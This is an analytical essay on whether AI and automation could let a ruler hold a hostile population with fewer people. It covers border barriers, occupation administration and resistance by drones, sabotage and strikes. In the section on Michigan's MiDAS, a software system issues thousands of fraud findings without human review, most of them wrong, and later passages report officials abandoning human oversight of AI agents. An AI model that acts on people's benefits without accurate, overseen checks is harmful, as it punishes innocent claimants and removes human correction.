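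People have got past the system in several ways. In November 2020 fence sensors malfunctioned, and soldiers caught a North Korean man about 14 hours after he crossed, according to The Korea Times (2023). In February 2021 cameras filmed a man ten times after he swam ashore and alarms rang, but soldiers did nothing, and more than six hours passed before they caught him, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021). In January 2022 cameras detected someone climbing the fence towards the North, but the six soldiers who went to the spot found no trace, Associated Press (2022) reported.

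Better software might have made soldiers respond to the alarm about the swimmer, since people are less likely to ignore an alarm that is usually right. It would have helped less in 2022, when six people had to find someone who had already left the spot.

Detection inside the DMZ still has gaps. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers who were opening a patrol path. According to 김, it lay about ten metres south of the demarcation line and had been there for at least a year. South Korea had evidently not stopped the people who buried the mine or found it afterwards. Its plastic case makes it hard to detect. The army chief of staff now wants robots and drones to go in first, but he acknowledges gaps in the technology and worries that a machine could stray across the line and cause an incident (Bahk, 2026, *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks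 with Brunson*).

A shortage of computing power may also hold the plan back. The Asia Business Daily found that the South Korean military has only about 500 of the 50,000 graphics processors it says it needs for AI, and nowhere to put many more. However, the 50,000 would serve all military AI, and recognising a person at a fence takes little computing, so the shortage seems more likely to delay the plan than to stop it. Even if the plan succeeds, the army will still need 6,000 guards for a strip of land where almost nobody lives.

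### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

Israel had already reduced its troops along the Gaza border, where it relied on sensors and remote guns. The barrier it completed there in December 2021 was about 65 kilometres long, with a six-metre-high fence and an underground concrete wall to block tunnels. According to PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, an investigation with The Washington Post, cameras and radar on towers could detect a person more than nine kilometres away, and seven balloons carried more cameras. Soldiers in a distant control room could aim and fire heavy machine guns mounted on towers every few hundred metres. A former operator said that the soldiers usually scared away people who approached the fence by shooting near them.

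In February 2025, Israel's military published its inquiry into the Hamas attack. It found that the army had stationed fewer troops along the border because it was confident in the barrier, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. In the regional command's worst case, about 70 attackers would infiltrate at two points. About 5,000 came, and they killed more than 1,160 people in a day.

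The attack began at about 6:30 in the morning with thousands of rockets, which drove many soldiers into shelters. According to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, Hamas drones then dropped explosives on communication towers and remote-controlled guns while snipers shot out cameras. Fighters used explosives and bulldozers to break through the fence in about 30 places. Three of the seven balloons were already out of service, and PBS heard that the attackers had cut another loose.

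At least one gun tower, near Kissufim, fired on fighters approaching the fence. PBS verified attacks on at least two others but could not tell from the videos how badly they were damaged. It is therefore unclear how many guns the attackers destroyed and how many still worked but had nobody able to fire them.

Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once headed the military's fence administration, told PBS that Hamas had cut the single control system that the whole area depended on. Helicopters arrived but could not shoot, because their crews relied on someone on the ground to tell them which people were Israeli.

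This was a correlated failure, in which machines that seem to back each other up all fail at once because they share a weakness. Suppose each of ten guns has a 10% chance of failing on a given morning. If the failures are independent, all ten fail on one morning in ten billion. But if the guns share a control link that an attacker has a 5% chance of cutting, the chance of losing all ten is at least 5%. Adding a hundred guns to the same link would not reduce that risk. Human guards can also fail together, for instance if they all shelter from the same rockets, but a soldier with a rifle can keep fighting after an attacker cuts the control link.

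At Nahal Oz, a base a few hundred metres from the fence, lookouts detected the attack promptly, but the response failed. According to the military's investigation, as reported in Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, a lookout spotted the first attackers at 6:31, before they broke through, and reported them at once. By 6:42 the lookouts' commander had told all forces where the attackers were. But only one sentry was guarding the base, its watchtowers were empty, and its machine guns were locked in a store. The standby unit had four people. Only 162 soldiers were there, about half the usual number, because it was a weekend, and only 91 of them carried weapons.

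Sixty-five attackers came in the first half hour, and about 250 were inside the Nahal Oz base at the height of the attack. Fifty-three soldiers died, including 16 lookouts. The first special forces arrived at 1:30 p.m., seven hours after the first report. One officer said the fence was only meant to delay attackers by 15 minutes. That delay might have let the soldiers collect their weapons and reach their positions, but they would still have been badly outnumbered until the afternoon.

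That officer was speaking to the Israeli broadcaster N12. Its investigation, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, found that much of the promised automation had never existed. Another officer recalled two robots that patrolled the barrier when journalists visited and otherwise did nothing. A senior project official complained that "they sold dreams to the residents." Of an estimated budget of 5 billion shekels, only 122 million, or about 2%, went on the fence above ground, and most of the rest on stopping tunnels. Commanders had asked to replace the outdated machine guns with naval-style cannon, but the army refused because of the cost.

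Many of N12's sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to shift the blame. Israel's defence ministry replied that the barrier had disrupted more than 30 tunnels, that its sensors gave early warning, and that the fence met its requirement, which covered infiltration but not a mass breach with explosives. The timeline at Nahal Oz supports the ministry's claim about early warning. The ministry's published reply did not rebut what N12 reported about the robots.

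### How much the Gaza attack says about an occupation

The barrier was only one reason there were so few troops. The Times of Israel reports that the army had also diverted forces to the West Bank. Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas did not want a large war, and three months earlier the prime minister had ordered the military to shift its focus to other fronts. No published account separates the effect of the machines from that of these decisions. A garrison that had no machines but was sized for 70 attackers would probably have collapsed too.

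Israel was also guarding the edge of a blockaded territory, not holding the population inside it. It had withdrawn its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, so Hamas could assemble thousands of fighters and rehearse on mock-ups of Israeli compounds. Hamas posted some of the training videos online. An occupier with patrols and informants in every district would be more likely to discover a force that large before it attacked. But it would have hundreds of small perimeters to guard, many with hostile people living beside them, and twenty attackers might be enough to wreck a substation.

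Better machines might also have helped. If the guns were on several separate links, cutting one would not disable them all, and guns that could fire without an operator might keep working with no link at all, at the risk of shooting the wrong people. The Ukrainian robot that held a crossroads for 45 days survived partly because the Russians did not know what was there, whereas Hamas carried maps of Israel's fixed towers. But attackers can now also buy better drones, and any defence that depends on a few control rooms gives them an obvious target.

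The risk of automating a border depends heavily on where the army sends the soldiers it frees. South Korea's plan keeps combat units behind the border fence, where they could respond if the sensors failed. Israel had sent forces to the West Bank, and on the morning of the 7 October 2023 attack it had too few soldiers near Gaza to respond in time. Keeping the freed soldiers nearby is safer, but it reduces much of the manpower saving.

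## Automating the administration of a held population

Administering a held population includes keeping the water and power on, handling the paperwork for identity cards, taxes and salaries, paying pensions, rationing fuel, licensing shops, and running courts, prisons and schools. Soldiers can protect a substation from saboteurs, but it still needs engineers to run it. In rich countries the government employs about 18% of workers, or roughly 80 people for every 1,000 inhabitants, which is four times the force ratio in Malaya. A ruler who wants little from a population can do without some of these services, such as schools, but people need water even under curfew.

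### Why rulers keep local officials

Most rulers of hostile populations get nearly all of this labour from the population itself. Around 1900, about 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service governed some 300 million people for Britain. They could do so because a far larger number of Indians kept the land records and collected the taxes. The sociologist Max Weber thought almost any conqueror could do this. In his view, quoted by Pfiffner (2010) in *US Blunders in Iraq*, a well-ordered bureaucracy keeps running under enemy occupation and the enemy "merely needs to change the top officials". Local officials speak the language and know the faults in the equipment, and their neighbours are used to dealing with them.

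A ruler who relies on officials to administer a held population gives them some power. They can delay work, as René Carmille did when he ran France's statistical service under the German occupation. He held up punch-card work that would have helped to identify Jews, until the Germans arrested him in 1944. A clerk who types an arrest list can warn the people on it. A mayor can bargain, for instance by offering to collect a tax if the garrison releases some prisoners.

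Officials can also resign, which hurts a ruler more when many of them go, because a dozen compliant judges are much easier to find than ten thousand compliant teachers. Norway's Supreme Court justices resigned together in December 1940, and the occupation authorities soon replaced them. When most of Norway's teachers refused to join a Nazi-run teachers' union in 1942, the authorities arrested about 1,100 of them but still gave way.

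### Iraq after the dismissals of 2003

The Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq during the American-led occupation, deliberately dismissed local officials because it regarded members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party in the administration as a threat. In May 2003 its head, Paul Bremer, barred the party's top four ranks from government work, along with the top three layers of officials in every ministry, whether or not they were senior party members.

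Bremer expected de-Baathification to affect about 20,000 people. Pfiffner puts the total at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party to keep their jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations gives about 30,000, perhaps because it counts only people fired from ministries. The Health Ministry lost a third of its staff and eight of its twelve most senior officers. Even the highest estimate is only four people per 1,000 Iraqis, but the United States could not have replaced them with soldiers. It had roughly 150,000 troops in the country and could not have spared enough of them, and most did not speak Arabic.

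The CIA's station chief in Baghdad had warned Bremer that he was about to fire the key technicians who ran the electricity, water and transport systems. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported turmoil in ministries and hospitals. Looters had stripped many ministries in April, before the order, and war and sanctions had worn out the power grid, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble the dismissals caused. Electricity generation briefly passed its pre-war level that October, so the loss of senior staff alone did not stop the grid. One senior coalition official later said that the effects were less severe than critics claimed, but admitted having no evidence. The occupiers later wanted some of the dismissed staff back. An American general in Kirkuk exempted teachers and doctors on his own authority, and in April 2004 Bremer eased the policy so that thousands of teachers could return.

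The effect on public order is even harder to isolate, because Bremer dissolved the army a week after the first order. The Coalition Provisional Authority's *CPA Order 2* (2003) dismissed everyone who worked for the dissolved bodies in any capacity. The armed forces alone had 385,000 members, and 137,000 people had already registered to return to their posts. Pfiffner argues that both orders fuelled the insurgency and that the second did more damage. That seems right, since the second order left hundreds of thousands of militarily trained men without pay. Iraq is therefore good evidence that an occupier suffers when it dismisses officials it cannot replace, but weaker evidence that sacked clerks and teachers cause a revolt.

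With today's language models, Bremer could have had the personnel files translated and each official assessed individually, instead of issuing an order based on rank. The models could also have helped a small foreign staff keep paying salaries, but they could not have run the waterworks.

### AI agents in government offices

Paying salaries is desk work, done entirely with documents and records. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, are best suited to this half of administration. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 31 of 36 member governments, most of them in rich countries, used AI in their internal processes. A South Korean system cut the time officials spend preparing procurement documents by 70%. Iceland's chatbot handles 90% of the public's correspondence with the government's central portal. But only 10 of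 the 36 governments measured the effect of any of their AI systems, and the survey mostly covers 2023 and 2024, when agents were far weaker than they are now.

Some forecast savings are smaller than they look. AOC's *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases* cites an estimate by Britain's Alan Turing Institute that AI could automate up to 84% of repetitive public-service transactions and save 1,200 person-years of work a year. That is roughly 0.2% of the work of Britain's civil service, which has about half a million people. The figure is low because the institute assumed a saving of only one minute per transaction. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a US State Department official's estimate that a chatbot there saves each person about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week.

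America's Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has gone further in cutting staff. Its full-time permanent workforce fell by 15%, from 56,645 to 48,430, according to figures the agency sent to a senator, while staff in the field offices that the public visits fell by only 5%. The agency says automated self-service handles about 37% of calls to those offices, as NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* reports.

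The Trump administration wanted the cut anyway, so automation does not explain all of it. The agency also moved 1,000 field-office employees to the phones, and its inspector general found average total waits of 45 minutes to two hours in 2025, according to a critical account from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. KFF Health News describes a caller who asked how to prevent overpayments to his son. The phone bot kept giving canned answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and transferred him to a person.

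Unusual cases like his limit the savings because they take longer than routine ones. Suppose 5,000 clerks run a city's offices, and 80% of their cases are routine. If each unusual case takes four times as long as a routine one, each kind takes up half the clerks' time. An agent that handles every routine case would then free 2,500 clerks, minus any needed to check its work.

The best models can now do some of the harder work too, though not reliably. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November the best score was 82%, but that none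 of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Someone would still have to find and fix the rest. But renewing a shop licence is much simpler than planning a research project. It is closer to basic chart-making, which Epoch dropped from the test because a model usually got it right first time, and now partly automates.

Governments are starting to rely on agents without waiting for good results from such tests. Will reports that an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after staff cuts. The United Arab Emirates aims to move half of its federal operations, services and tasks to AI agents within two years, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), but nobody has yet measured a result. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate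 government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that the government also plans to train more than 80,000 employees to use agents, so it evidently expects to keep many of them.

The public also uses AI agents, which adds to administrators' work. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions where AI-written requests increased an office's workload. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims. An occupier could charge a fee for each application or ignore most of them, but people who cannot get a permit legally will try to do without one.

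### Pumps, prison wings and classrooms

The other half of administration is work that somebody has to do on site. When a pump fails at a waterworks, sensors can detect the loss of pressure, and a model can identify a failed bearing as the probable cause and order a new one. Somebody still has to drive there, shut off the supply, undo rusted bolts and lift out the motor. Robots do best where jobs are much alike, as in China, where robots mounted on bucket trucks connect wires to live power lines with a crew on the ground. Repairs are far harder for them in an old pumping station that plumbers have altered over the decades.

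AI can still reduce the skill a repair requires. A mechanic in the occupying army could photograph an unfamiliar pump and get instructions in his own language from a manual written in another. The occupier would need as many repair workers as before, but fewer of them would have to be local.

It matters how much local skill the work takes. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine in March 2022 but kept its Ukrainian staff at work and pressed them to sign contracts with a Russian operator. By early 2024 the workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to about 4,500. The plant could operate with fewer people partly because its reactors had stopped generating power. Running all six again with so few experienced people would have been much riskier.

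Prisons look easier to automate, since the building already restricts where everyone can go. The Dutch opened a high-technology prison at Lelystad in 2006. Electronic wristbands tracked the prisoners, and microphones listened for raised voices. According to press reports at the time, it needed six guards for 150 prisoners, compared with 15 in an ordinary prison. If those were posts staffed around the clock, the prison needed about 44 fewer guards across all shifts. But its prisoners were serving only a few months and had little reason to risk a longer sentence by attacking a guard, and the reports date from its opening.

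Measured staff ratios from other highly automated prisons are hard to find. South Korea announced a trial of patrol robots at a prison in Pohang in 2012, and Hong Kong has tested a robotic arm that searches prisoners' faeces for drugs. Neither machine breaks up fights or takes sick prisoners to hospital. When thousands of prison guards in New York State went on strike in February 2025, the state still needed people to replace them, despite having cameras and electric locks. The governor sent in thousands of National Guard soldiers, some of whom stayed for months.

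Part of teaching is desk work, which AI does well. In a 2024 trial in Edo State, Nigeria, pupils used a chatbot in after-school English lessons, with teachers in the room to guide them. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than other pupils, a large gain for six weeks of lessons. A ruler could use such software to teach its own curriculum with less qualified staff, though each class would still need an adult to keep order.

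### Forty thousand fraud findings without a caseworker

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The state also cut roughly 400 jobs at the agency that paid the benefit. MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records. If an employer reported three months' wages as one sum, the software could spread them evenly across the period, so someone who lost a job in January and claimed in March appeared to have claimed while still working.

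The software then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account he no longer checked, and gave him ten days to answer. It treated a missing reply as an admission of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, and the state took the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people learned of the accusation only then, after the deadline for an appeal had passed.

By August 2015 MiDAS had made 40,195 findings of fraud with no human involvement, and a state review found that 85% of them were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, of which 44% were wrong. Even hurried officials evidently caught some errors, but they missed many. *From Democracies to Autocracies* finds the same weakness in several newer systems, where officials do not carry out the checks meant to provide human oversight.

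Correcting the errors also took labour. If each of the 62,784 reviews took half a working day, they would have kept about 140 people busy for a year. A modern model would be less likely to misread the wage records, and it could telephone the claimant. But it would not help if the government kept the rule that silence means guilt. In a hostile city, where people avoid official calls and move without registering, that rule would cut off many innocent families. A local clerk could have told the agency that a family had moved in with a grandmother. If the system controlled rations, the families it cut off would go hungry or turn to whoever else had food, possibly the insurgents.

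### Could a ruler do without collaborators?

The case that AI would free a ruler from relying on local officials is strongest for a foreign occupier, who needs interpreters and clerks from the first day. AI agents can read the land register, answer residents in their own dialect and calculate every pension. Far fewer people would see an arrest list, so fewer could leak it. Delays would be easier to spot because software can compare how long each office takes to process the same form. A domestic regime would gain less because it already speaks the language, but it too could keep paying its soldiers if the treasury's clerks walked out.

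A ruler could benefit from automation without replacing every official. If AI agents could keep salaries and rations going for two months, officials who went on strike would run out of money before the ruler had to concede, and that prospect alone might deter them from striking.

AI agents, however, depend on what people in the field tell them. If a foreman reports that a working pump is broken, or a village head claims rations for forty people who have died, the records will still look orderly. The ruler can send someone to check, which takes labour, or install sensors, which someone has to maintain.

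Local officials also know things that are not in any file. In 2018, researchers working with the tax authority in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, had neighbourhood chiefs collect property tax in some randomly chosen areas and state agents collect it in others. The chiefs brought in 44% more revenue, mainly because they knew which households could pay. An occupier might get part of this benefit by persuading chiefs to share what they know, but it would need their continued cooperation to keep the information up to date.

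Standing among neighbours is harder to automate. A village elder can settle a quarrel over a well because both families will have to live with him afterwards. An AI agent may propose a fairer settlement, but if one family ignores it, the ruler has to send soldiers. Rulers who are willing to govern by fear can do without this standing, but they have to send soldiers more often.

An occupier with good AI agents could probably do without many of the clerks and interpreters it would once have needed, but would probably still need engineers, nurses and prison guards. These remaining workers would be harder to replace, and the engineers could demand a lot in return for keeping the water running.

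## How a hostile population can answer a force that relies on machines

A force can replace eight watchmen with two people and a set of cameras only while the cameras work. Hostile residents have reason to disable the cameras or attack their operators, and some may acquire machines of their own. The force then has to respond, which may take more people. The manpower saved in the first month could shrink by the third year, or grow if the force adapts faster than the residents.

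### Broken cameras in London and Hong Kong

In August 2023 London extended its Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ), where drivers of more polluting vehicles pay a daily charge, to the whole city. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, installed about 2,700 more cameras to enforce it, according to a ruling by Britain's information regulator (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2025). Opponents of the charge attacked the cameras. Police recorded 987 offences in seven months, 220 for theft and 767 for damage (Guernsey Press, 2023). Campaigners counted 4,536 damaged cameras in little over a year (South West Londoner, *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023*). The campaigners had a reason to exaggerate, but one police report can cover several cameras, so the police figure probably understates how many were hit.

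TfL keeps the repair bill secret because it believes publishing the figure would encourage more attacks. It says only that the cost is "significantly lower than £45m", which is roughly the price of 4,536 new cameras at £10,000 each.

Camera repairs take few people in a peaceful city. Police recorded an average of 141 offences a month. If each offence required a repair that took two technicians half a day, the work would occupy about eight people full time. In a hostile city, the technicians would need protection. If eight soldiers escorted each pair, the same repairs would take about 38 people in total. Posting one guard at each of the 2,700 cameras day and night would take far more, about 13,000.

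The scheme survived the damage. About 95% of vehicles met the emission standard in autumn 2023, and 96.7% did a year later, according to the Greater London Authority. Most drivers already owned a car that complied, so the cameras had to influence only a small minority. They were less useful for catching the people who attacked them. A 2024 Metropolitan Police disclosure lists only six people who had been arrested and faced further action. London's police chief said the attacks were taking up a "significant amount" of police resources, according to City AM's *ULEZ camera vandalism requiring 'significant amount' of resources from Met*. Counter-terrorism officers eventually identified a man who had blown up a camera in December 2023, and he received a 15-year sentence in October 2026.

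Protesters in Hong Kong had more to fear from cameras, because the police might use them to identify people. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that protesters had targeted metro cameras 1,100 times by early November 2019. They also cut down 20 "smart" lampposts, which carried sensors and cameras, according to Privacy International's *Hong Kong protesters cut down and study the city's smart lampposts*. The city had put up only 50 by then, out of a planned 400.

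Hong Kong's government spent HK$1.6 million, or about US$200,000, on replacing security cameras, and 25 times as much on repairing 740 sets of traffic lights, according to the South China Morning Post's *Government spent more than HK$66 million to repair damaged public facilities*. The camera figure probably excludes those in the metro, which a separate company runs.

Hong Kong's government outlasted the protests, arrested more than 10,000 people and then built a much larger camera network. The city had about 11,000 surveillance cameras at the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026). TVB News' *Security Bureau expects 6mn surveillance cameras will be installed by 2028* (2026) reports that the government plans to have 60,000 by 2028 and has asked for about HK$4 billion to install them, which is 2,500 times what it spent on replacing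 cameras after the protests. Protesters can disable a district's cameras for a few weeks, but they cannot outspend a rich government that stays in power.

### Attacks on operators, technicians and suppliers

An army can buy a new robot, but it needs months to recruit and train a new operator. Defense One's *In a Robot War, Kill the Humans*, a 2020 opinion piece, argues that armies will therefore increasingly attack the people who operate, maintain and build enemy robots. It adds that these deaths would shock the public more than a soldier's death in battle, because families had believed the jobs were safe.

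Rebels in Mali have attacked the ground stations that control the army's drones. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) reports that the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group, struck the control centre for the army's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s at Tessalit in September 2025. Small drones also hit the TB2 control station at Kidal during the assault on the town in April 2026. A TB2 flies too high for most rebels to reach, but its control station stays in one place on the ground. Hamas exploited a similar weakness when it cut the control system for the guns on the Gaza barrier.

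Threats can work without fighting. The company that supplied Hong Kong's smart lampposts ended its contract because of the damage and the threats to its employees. Protesters also published police officers' home addresses, which senior officers described to CNN (2019) as "psychological war". In London, a court gave a suspended sentence to someone who had threatened the contractors installing and maintaining the ULEZ cameras.

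Guarding 200 technicians at home, with one guard at each house day and night, would take about 970 guards, almost five per technician. Housing the technicians together inside a base would take far fewer. But local technicians have parents and cousins in the town, and a threat to a cousin can be enough to make someone resign.

Operators are easier to protect because they can work far away. American crews have flown armed drones over Afghanistan from bases in the United States, and an occupier could keep its operators at home too. It would then depend on satellites or long cables to control its machines, and the people who change batteries and replace broken tracks would still have to work nearby.

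### Drones against isolated outposts

An outpost on a hill once gave 30 soldiers a large advantage, since attackers had to cross open ground under fire. Small drones now let attackers several kilometres away drop explosives behind the walls. This matters for manpower because a holding force needs many such outposts, each with a small garrison.

Rebels in Myanmar have used drones this way on a very large scale. After the army seized power in February 2021, new armed groups formed with few rifles and little ammunition. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold 2026) describes how they adapted commercial drones, many built for farming, to hit fortified positions they could not otherwise have attacked. The army had about 350,000 personnel, or roughly 6.5 for every 1,000 inhabitants. By 2023 it was pulling them back to fortified towns and highways and giving up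 parts of the countryside.

In late 2023 three older ethnic armies launched a joint offensive, Operation 1027, in which drones probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs on army positions. Resistance fighters took the town of Shadaw without a firefight, according to *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by the conflict monitor ACLED. By the end of 2024 the resistance held over 40% of the country. Drones contributed to these gains, but the army was also exhausted after three years of fighting, and the ethnic armies planned well and captured artillery as they advanced.

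The army regained some ground in 2025. It had bought 2,000 to 3,000 farming drones of its own and put better jammers in almost all its major bases. China had restricted exports of drones and parts to the rebels, and the price of a farming drone had risen from $3,000 in 2023 to $6,250. One small group told ACLED it had lost seven drones to jammers and gone back to fighting on the ground. Arnold finds that the rebels failed to adopt drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot stop, although Narang (2025), a retired Indian brigadier, says they did adopt them. By early 2026 the army was carrying out most of the drone strikes. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* attributes 40 of 55 recorded strikes to the army and 12 to the newer resistance forces.

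The recovery also took many people. The army put more than 70,000 new conscripts into its offensives, equal to a fifth of its earlier strength. Even so, by August 2025 it had retaken only a few strategic towns and highways, and rebels still held most of the towns and rural land it had lost the year before. The army was evidently still short of men despite having more machines. ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar's military capitalizes on foreign support* found that abductions linked to conscription rose by 26% in 2025, while air and drone strikes rose by about 30%.

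In Colombia, drone attacks have spread quickly without giving rebels comparable territorial gains. The defence ministry recorded none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025, while ACLED counted 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. Arab News' *Drone attack kills 3 Colombian soldiers* gives a different ministry figure for 2024, 115. The attacks spread from 12 municipalities to 41. In December 2025, drones and home-made mortars killed at least six soldiers and injured 28 at a base in Aguachica, according to Colombia Reports' *At least 6 soldiers killed in northern Colombia drone and mortar attack* (2025). Colombia One reports that, according to the defence minister, the authorities jam a significant percentage of attacks but armed groups quickly find ways round the available technology. UNMAS (2026), the UN's mine-action service, reports that military casualties from all causes doubled between 2023 and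 2025.

The most detailed evidence on drone attacks on fixed positions comes from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Lyammouri and Milnes examined 245 drone incidents involving armed groups there and in neighbouring countries between September 2023 and July 2026. About 69% struck fixed positions such as bases, militia camps and police posts, and the defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten cases.

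Mali's army and its Russian partners have since abandoned several positions in the north. They lost Kidal in April 2026 to a joint assault by the FLA and JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, and also withdrew from Ber and Tessit, according to ACLED's *Héni Nsaibia on fall of Kidal as a turning point* (2026). Tessalit followed within days. Chatham House's *Mali attacks show security cannot be delivered by military means alone* (2026) attributes part of the failure to the regime's weak intelligence networks. Russia's war in Ukraine had also left fewer Russians available for Mali, according to Just Security, so drones again explain only part of the retreat.

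Lyammouri and Milnes used the recorded attacks and Ukrainian training data to simulate several levels of defence for these outposts. An integrated counter-drone system cut expected losses by 48% to 89%, depending on the type of site. But the system does nothing against fighters who arrive on motorcycles at the same time, so each site still needed its perimeter troops. Equipment at pumping stations also could not protect the pipeline between them, which needed mobile patrols. No base in the region has tested these simulated results.

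Published accounts give no figure for how many extra soldiers an outpost needs once insurgents have drones. Suppose a force of 3,000 holds 100 outposts with 30 soldiers each. Adding one person to watch for drones and another to run the jammer, day and night, takes four more deployed soldiers per outpost, or 400 in all. If each garrison has to double to survive a combined attack by drones and fighters, the force needs 6,000. If it has no soldiers to add, it can instead merge its outposts into 50 garrisons of 60. Its headcount and force ratio then stay the same, but it has left half the places it used to hold. The armies of Myanmar and Mali both chose to withdraw from weaker positions.

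These wars had gone well beyond the scattered attacks that Quinlivan's ratios were meant for. An occupier of a disarmed city with closed borders would face fewer drones, at least at first.

### Strikes and refusal to pay

People without weapons can refuse to work. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, to collect reparations in coal. Miners, railway workers and officials refused to cooperate. The occupiers built up a force of around 100,000 soldiers, expelled well over 100,000 people and brought in thousands of their own railway workers, yet for months they got far less coal than Germany had delivered before the occupation. The German government paid the strikers with newly printed money, which fed hyperinflation, and called off the resistance in September.

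With today's machines, an occupier could identify every absent miner by noon and stop his rations by evening, and drones could break up a picket line. Hunger might end the strike, as money troubles ended the resistance in 1923. But a miner forced back to work can still work slowly, and a camera at the pit gate would show only that he had turned up. To catch him, the occupier would need foremen who know the work and are willing to report him.

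After the 2021 coup, Myanmar's army suspended more than 125,000 teachers who had joined the strikes against it. Suspending them took little more than a list of names, but it put no teachers back in the classrooms. The army could withstand the loss because it still controlled the state's oil and gas revenues, which do not depend on teachers. Strikes are therefore weakest against a ruler whose income comes from gas or minerals. They could weaken elsewhere too as automation spreads. Large open-pit mines already use driverless lorries, so an occupier with enough technicians could keep some of them running through a strike.

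A population could once tie down soldiers by refusing to pay taxes. When the Palestinian town of Beit Sahour did this in 1989, Israeli forces blockaded it for about six weeks and went from house to house seizing furniture and goods. A government that can take tax directly from wages or bank accounts doesn't need soldiers to collect it, but it still needs people to collect from those who deal in cash or ignore its demands. London can use cameras to fine drivers automatically, but if a driver never pays, enforcement agents eventually come to take the car. They seized 530 vehicles from persistent evaders, according to Autotrade.ie's *530 vehicles seized from persistent penalty charge evaders in London's ULEZ*.

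### How states can regain the advantage

States can usually buy more machines than rebels can. Vision of Humanity, published by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports an argument that military power will increasingly depend on combining AI with robotics and mass-producing the result. This favours industrial states, above all China. The same article notes that armed groups can adapt openly available AI models, which export controls do not cover. But rebels who can copy the software still need motors, batteries and explosives, and China's restrictions on exports to Myanmar's rebels show how much a government can hinder them by cutting off parts.

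Armed groups can also stop improving. JNIM carries out more drone strikes than any other group in the Sahel, but when Lyammouri and Milnes wrote, it had shown no new capability for over a year. They think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of skill, keeps the region's groups from doing greater damage.

Surveillance could stop a group while it is still preparing a drone attack. Myanmar's rebels spent almost a year preparing one attack on an airbase with 24 drones, and lost a dozen drones in trials and the operation. Lyammouri and Milnes also find that groups prepare for months or years before a new kind of strike. In that time a group has to buy parts, train pilots and recruit people who might talk. A government that already monitors purchases, phones and travel has many chances to notice, and it needs to arrest only a few people if it acts early. This would fit the finding that Chinese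 cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, probably because police reached the organisers first.

Evidence that surveillance stops armed groups from forming is harder to find, because a group that never formed leaves no record. Hong Kong's police say 5,000 new cameras helped them make 1,300 arrests by the end of 2025, according to The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network*, but the cases include ordinary crimes such as robbery. The city has also had a harsh national security law since 2020, so we can't credit the cameras alone with the absence of mass protests. Still, Myanmar's rebels could train in areas with few soldiers and smuggle parts across long borders, and residents of a closely monitored city would find it much harder to train or smuggle.

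### Being everywhere and choosing the moment

A holding force has to protect all its posts every day, while insurgents can choose one post and attack when they are ready. An essay from the Hoover Institution forecast that cheap autonomous weapons would help insurgents attack bases and supply convoys, which are easy to find. It also noted that insurgents can wear down a foreign power without seizing territory, as long as they keep fighting visibly. But it attributed past American failures to poor strategy, so a better defence against drones would not by itself have won those wars.

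The advantage of choosing when to attack depends on how the defence scales. Suppose a force has to protect 500 sites from an armed group that can send all 40 of its drones to any one of them. If each interceptor destroys one drone, the force needs 40 at every site, or 20,000 in total. One jammer, however, can in principle stop any number of radio-controlled drones within its range, so 500 jammers would be enough even if the group had 400 drones. Drones guided by cable or by onboard AI do not need the radio link, so the force needs interceptors or guns against them. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, an integrated defence stopped about 90% of standard drones but only 51% of those guided by cable.

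Software favours the force holding the territory, because that force has to be everywhere. Once a program can recognise a face or search a phone record, a government can run copies of it on 60,000 cameras without hiring 60,000 people. Long-range surveillance drones also help the holder in open country, where fighters have to move, as the PKK found in south-eastern Turkey. Cheap attack drones mainly help insurgents, because the holder's outposts and control stations are fixed, while the person flying the drone can leave.

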